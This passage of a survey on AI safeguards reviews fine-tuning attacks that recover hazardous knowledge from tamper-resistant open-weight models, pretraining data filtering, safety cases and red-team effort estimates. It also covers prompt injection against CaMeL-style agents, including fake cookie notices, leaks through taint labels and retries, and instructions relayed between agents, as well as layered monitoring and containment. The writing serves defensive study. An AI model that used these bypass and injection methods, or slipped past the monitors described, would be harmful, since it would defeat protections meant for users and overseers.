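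There are so many possible changes that a claim of resistance needs a limit. Qi and colleagues compare such a limit to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the last method in the table above. Its designers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning with different settings.

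Qi and colleagues repeated three of these attacks on TAR using its designers' code. The designers had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices during training. The best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

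RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning, showed the same weakness. Its designers' code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. With the order shuffled, the most successful of five fine-tuning runs made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the learning rates tested.

An attacker can run the training several times and keep the best result, so an evaluator who reports a single run or the average of several makes the defence look stronger than it is.

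Other small choices in testing also changed whether a defence appeared to work. Fine-tuning attacks worked more reliably with a widely used training library than with the designers' code. With the first version of TAR, testers could raise accuracy from about 25% to over 45% without retraining the model, by presenting the questions in its normal chat format and reading the whole answer. The second version fixed this, but the model often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions, and it scored 4.8% on a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% without the defence.

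The researchers also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the first few training steps produced extremely large gradients, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Starting with smaller steps largely avoided this. TAR had made one way of training unstable but left the knowledge recoverable, much as some image defences had spoiled the gradient without fixing the weakness.

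Later work suggests the problem is general. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models with nine tampering attacks and found that current defences added after pretraining mostly failed. It also cites an observation that developers often report resistance to thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best methods withstand only several hundred. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning is not the only threat, because someone who runs a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

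### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

A developer could instead filter out the dangerous material before pretraining. The model then never trains on the removed documents, which is what exact unlearning would achieve for those documents. This is arguably easier to verify, because a reviewer can inspect the filter and measure how many dangerous documents it misses, without working out what billions of parameters contain.

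*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version had a second program recheck some of the flagged documents, which added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

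They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models resisted this training for about 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those defences but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics.

The experiment also gives relearning tests a baseline they had lacked. Deeb and Roger had noted that if a model relearns a topic within some number of steps, nobody can tell whether it remembered the topic or learned it afresh. The filtered models show roughly how slowly a model learns when it starts without the knowledge. Che and colleagues measured recoveries within 16 steps, which is so much faster that fresh learning is an unlikely explanation, although the two studies used different models.

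Still, running 10,000 training steps is not a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, since WMDP's questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much data of that quality an attacker would need.

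Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the attacker supplies. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer questions about dangerous biology. Adding circuit breaking, the technique behind representation rerouting, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. An attacker who already has the right documents may not gain much from the model, but a model that can search the web might find documents that the attacker would not.

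The measurements have limits too. A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models being tested score each answer separately, without seeing the others. Attacks on the filtered models' internal activity worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not when answers were scored separately, perhaps because the attacks had improved the models' guessing. The models were also weak for their size. The researchers stress that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could recover.

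Filtering training data seems to work better on precise knowledge than on general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic and other harmful text did not consistently make another group's models more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that a model can produce insults or agree to a harmful request without having learned any particular facts, but cannot describe a laboratory technique it has never encountered.

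Outsiders can verify filtering only if the developer discloses how it filtered the data. Several leading companies have said they filter dangerous material from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none included precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

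## Building a case for trusting a deployed system

Like the other defences so far, filtering dangerous text out of the training data lowers a risk by an amount nobody can measure exactly, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can look for faults in them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

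### Four premises for one safeguard

Suppose a chatbot can give answers that would help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer relies on an output filter to block them. The developer claims that, with the filter in place, the chatbot adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. That claim depends on four premises.

1. The threat model covers the people who would really try to get this help.
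2. The tests were strong enough to find what those people would find.
3. The model and filter that the public uses are the ones that the developer tested.
4. The developer will notice when something changes, and will act in time.

The list follows the outline of a longer one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom were researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. All four premises have to be true for the case to hold, so doubts about them accumulate. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴).

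### Who would attack it

Clymer and colleagues limit their example to novices, meaning individuals with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Their case therefore needs a separate claim that the assistant cannot cause harm of this kind except by helping novices along one stated route. Specialists can support this claim by working through the possible routes and testing what the unprotected model can do. The claim fails if a trained team uses the model, or if someone finds a route that the specialists did not list.

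A threat model can also assume too capable an attacker. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers routinely give attackers access and knowledge that few real ones would have. They examine a published attack on a hospital program that flags staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker was assumed to be a doctor or nurse who had full access to the program and knew every time a record was opened in a week, about 82,000 times on average. With accurate knowledge of only 30% of these, the attacker still got the target record past the program 70% of the time, down from 77%, but the innocent-looking requests meant to cover it succeeded only 25% of the time, down from 100%. Even 30% is about 24,700 record openings a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140.

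A developer who overestimates the adversary may reject a useful safeguard. Underestimating the adversary is usually worse because it makes the safety case false, so a cautious developer will accept some overestimation.

### How much effort an attack takes

Clymer and colleagues describe a procedure in which specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to get them answered. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, a kind of report on effort that most published defences lack.

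An "uplift model" then converts the curves into an estimate of risk. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a novice gives up after 20 weeks. Twenty weeks of work gives a 1% chance of success without the chatbot and a 5% chance with an unprotected one. If getting past the filter takes eight weeks, the novice has 12 weeks left to work with the chatbot, which gives a 2% chance. The filter therefore cuts the chatbot's contribution from four percentage points to one.

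The estimate depends heavily on how long novices persist, which the developer can learn only by asking specialists. Someone willing to spend 28 weeks would still have 20 left after beating the filter, and so a 5% chance of succeeding. The estimate also depends on the red team having found the quickest attack. If somebody posts a jailbreak that anyone can copy in a minute, the filter no longer delays novices by eight weeks.

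Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are on average more capable than the novices they stand in for, and who have competitive resources and good incentives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, who may share blind spots. The paper acknowledges that although red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, relating this to overall risk needs more research.

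### Whether the public gets the tested system

The tested safeguards can differ from the deployed ones, provided they are no stronger, which lets Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately. Repeatedly banning red teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. The developer instead tells them when the system would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

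Evidence for the third premise includes configuration records and results from repeating some of the tests on the live service. The premise fails if the developer compresses the model after testing, does not apply the filter to some customers, or connects the model to tools that the testers did not have. The test environment can also differ from its description, as happened in 2026, when the isolation that evaluators had assumed around AI agents failed.

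### Noticing change

A safety case also needs a plan for what happens after release, when many more people start attacking the system. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps working and follows social media and black markets as an attacker would. The developer retrains both the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

In the example, the developer has a month, an admittedly arbitrary figure, to correct a problem. The developer therefore has to estimate risk a month ahead, including the case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate reaches it.

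This premise fails unnoticed when an attacker finds a jailbreak and tells nobody. If the filter does not detect the harmful answers, it records no incident, and the developer's estimate of the risk stays the same.

### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | Premises it mainly supports | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive testing with a stated budget | 2 | Attacks that need more skill, time or luck |
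| Public competition | 1 and 2 | Attacks invented after it closes |
| Bug bounty | 2 and 4 | Attacks that their finders keep or sell |
| Outside evaluators with deep access | 2 and 3 | Whatever their time and access did not cover |
| Cryptographic proof or hardware attestation | 3 | Whether the tested system was any good |

Competitions bring in a wide variety of people, who can find attacks that an automated search misses, as in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. Organisers should report how many people took part, how long they tried and what they could win, because the failure of even a hundred entrants is weak evidence for a defence if they had little motivation to break it.

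A bounty stays open, but a lack of submissions is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody can break the system, nobody has tried, or a finder got a better offer elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer also buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice might pay. The market price also sets an upper limit on the cost of an attack. If a working jailbreak sells for $500, a novice can get past the filter for $500 or less, even if the red team's curve showed a higher cost.

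Outside evaluators can choose tests the developer would rather avoid. How much they add depends on their access. An evaluator who can only send queries learns roughly what a customer could, while one who also has the model's parameters, a version without the filter and the deployment records can fine-tune the model, attack each safeguard separately and check that the live system matches the tested one. Outside evaluators can also bring attacks the developer has never seen, as the UK AI Security Institute did for Che and colleagues' study of tampering attacks. Their independence is weaker if the developer pays them, picks them or can block publication.

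Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation address the narrower question of whether the deployed system is the one that was tested. The cryptographic method is the zero-knowledge proof, already mentioned for private training. In attestation, a chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can compare this fingerprint with that of the tested version, but has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

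Both methods show that a stated procedure ran, but not that the procedure is sound. As Cebere and colleagues note, a zero-knowledge proof does not check how the algorithm behaves on the underlying data. An attested filter has every weakness the tested filter had. In the example of the 90% premises, perfect attestation would make the third premise certain but raise the reviewer's overall confidence only from 66% to 73%.

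### Restricting what an agent can do

The safeguards discussed so far have to recognise an attack. For AI agents, a developer can instead limit what a successful attack could achieve. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison passes on the principle behind such designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with serious consequences.

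CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is the best-known attempt to apply this principle to prompt injection. To explain it, Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document. The document's name and Bob's address are in meeting notes.

1. A "privileged" language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, send it.
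2. A "quarantined" model, which cannot use any tools, reads the notes and returns the name and address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with the sources it came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, it may send email freely to a trusted address but must ask the user about any other.

If the notes contain a hidden order from an attacker to delete files, the order has no effect, because the model that plans the actions never reads the notes. The first two steps alone, which Willison proposed in 2023, would still let the attacker replace Bob's address with another. The labels and policies are meant to catch that substitution.

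The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan. The policies also limit where data may go. Such a guarantee is a much stronger claim than a low attack success rate, because it covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

The argument from CaMeL's design is a stronger reason to trust it than its test results are. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran CaMeL on the 629 attack cases of AgentDojo, and none succeeded. But *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced this benchmark, describes its attacks as relatively simple. The result is a useful check that the program works as described, but would be weak evidence by itself.

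### What lies outside the guarantee

A malicious web page can still make the quarantined model return a false summary, which the plan will then use. Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. If users have to approve actions too often, they start to approve everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he finds such policies hard to think through himself.

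An attacker who cannot add actions to the plan may still influence which planned actions the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes a plan with many branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent will follow its legitimate plan, click the notice and land on a malicious website. Policies help little here because a click could log in, delete a file or do nothing important, depending on what is under the pointer.

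The interpreter's labels can also be wrong. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. In a simplified form of one example, a program starts with a flag set to "rich" and clears it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so the interpreter never labels the flag as secret. An email that depends on the flag can then go out and reveal that the balance is high.

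Another gap is the untracked loop outside the interpreter that starts another attempt when a policy blocks a run. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run can leak one bit, and an attacker can recover the whole secret through repeated runs. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used a proof-checking program to prove its tracking correct. The verified interpreter itself calls the language model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. If the proof is right, the two successful attacks must have used something that the theorem does not forbid.

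Agents that are individually secure may be insecure when connected. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three CaMeL agents, one to query a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate them. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A malicious instruction in the database passed harmlessly through the database agent and the coordinator as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

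They proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted source will accept some request in which untrusted text changes the plan. Their repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. Over 949 attacked tasks per model, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time with no defence, 0.5% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with the repair. No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in any of the three cases, so the benchmark could not show whether the defence had helped that model.

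### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL makes its plan before it reads anything, so it cannot handle a request such as "do the jobs listed in this email". It also needs the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions in both of their benchmarks before CaMeL performed reasonably well.

On 112 maintenance and operations tasks, using separate CaMeL agents reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. The repair for several agents reduced the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. If this pattern continues, the design will reduce success rates less as models improve.

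Other tests found larger losses. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, while *SecureClaw* completed 59. CaMeL ran through an adapter and the comparison comes from a competitor, so the result may understate what CaMeL can do. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks switched on. The experiments with several agents had no such policies, so their smaller losses came with only the guarantee about actions, not the one about data. For agents that operate a computer, Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Their plans needed about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

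A company could reasonably accept these losses for an assistant that handles payments, but they are probably too high for a general assistant. General assistants will continue to depend on safeguards that can miss an attack.

### Do several layers add up to safety?

Developers often respond to doubts about one safeguard by adding others. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks. If the same attacks fool all three, together they still miss 10%, which is no better than one filter.

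Even a small overlap in the attacks that filters miss can greatly raise their combined miss rate. Suppose that three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and that 1% of attacks always fool all three. If the filters fail independently on the rest, each misses about 9.1% of those. Together they miss 1% + 99% × 0.091³, or about 1.07% of all attacks, more than ten times the 0.1% they would miss if they were fully independent. An attacker who discovers what the 1% have in common can use it to get past all three filters every time.

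Foerster and colleagues tested two layers of defence that might have been independent. One compared what the agent saw on the screen with the web page's underlying code. The other used a different model to check the answer, since an image altered to fool one model often fails on another. The fake cookie notice defeated the comparison because the attacker had put it in the code too. The attack on the second layer made small changes to an advertisement's pixels, which caused the first model to return a location and a plausible explanation that fitted its instructions, leaving the second model no inconsistency to detect.

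A safety case that relies on several layers of defence has to report what share of attacks got past all of them, and the attacks tested should include some designed against the whole combination. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates gives an optimistic estimate of that share unless the developer has evidence that the layers fail independently.

Eykholt and colleagues offer a different argument for layered defences, which is that they give the defender time to react even if they don't stop every attack. Most attacks need a long series of queries that look nothing like ordinary use, so the defender can often detect an attack while it is being prepared. Willison is harsher about filters, and calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

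These positions are compatible because a filter's usefulness depends on what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed and that the developer bans an account after five attempts. Each account then gives the attacker a 4.9% chance of success, so an attacker needs about 20 accounts on average, which is a serious obstacle if each requires proof of identity. The same filter does very little against an attacker who sends malicious emails to other people's assistants, because that attacker has no account to lose and can practise on a private copy of the product.

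OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adopts layered defences as a general policy. The company no longer relies on isolation alone to contain its most capable models. It also monitors them in most settings, trains them without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. Because these measures differ in kind, they are less likely to fail together than three similar filters. A capable agent that recognises both the monitor and the barrier might still defeat them.

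### Should safeguards be secret?

Secrecy deprives attackers of feedback. Suppose that three independent layers each let through one attempt in ten. An attacker who learns only that the whole attempt failed needs about 1,000 tries on average. If the error messages reveal which layer blocked the attempt, the attacker may be able to beat each layer separately in about ten tries and combine the results, for a total of about 30. Secrecy also forces attackers to explore the system, which the defender can try to detect. Eykholt and colleagues complain that tests usually assume an adaptive attacker who already knows everything, which leaves out these benefits of secrecy.

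One argument against keeping a defence secret is Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. A developer can replace a leaked key in minutes, but cannot replace a leaked design that quickly. Secrecy may also add little protection. Nasr and colleagues usually beat the MELON defence even when the attacker did not know how it worked. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a defence. Some companies, for example, say they filter dangerous text from their training data but do not explain how.

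Foerster and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the user's task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict its plan, because a defence that survives such an attacker will also survive a less informed one. A safety case should make the same assumption. The developer can keep filter thresholds confidential, since it can change them, and newly found jailbreaks, since it will soon patch them. But it should show the whole design to outside evaluators, and should not count secrecy towards the protection it claims.

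### Where companies stood at the end of 2026

Safety cases moved from research papers into company policy during 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

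The guidelines include several measures that would support the fourth premise. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and live monitoring that alerts a person on call and can pause a run automatically. Developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, which would help show whether test results apply to ordinary use. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them without making a case for trusting the product it releases.

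By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as an internal process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before its public release. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. To judge the safety cases, outsiders would need access to them or someone they trust who has access.

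Embedded evaluators could fill that role. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reported that month that Anthropic had committed to this and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match it. The Greek technology news site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) that there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation. Without such standards, the pledges do not settle who appoints the evaluators, what they may inspect or whether they may publish an unwelcome result. OpenAI proposed international technical standards in September, but these would not require anyone's approval before a release.

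On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. They would first have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To decide when a model reaches a limit, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests.

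InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might play. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' progress on this measure, but the figures came from its internal code and nobody outside the company could verify them.
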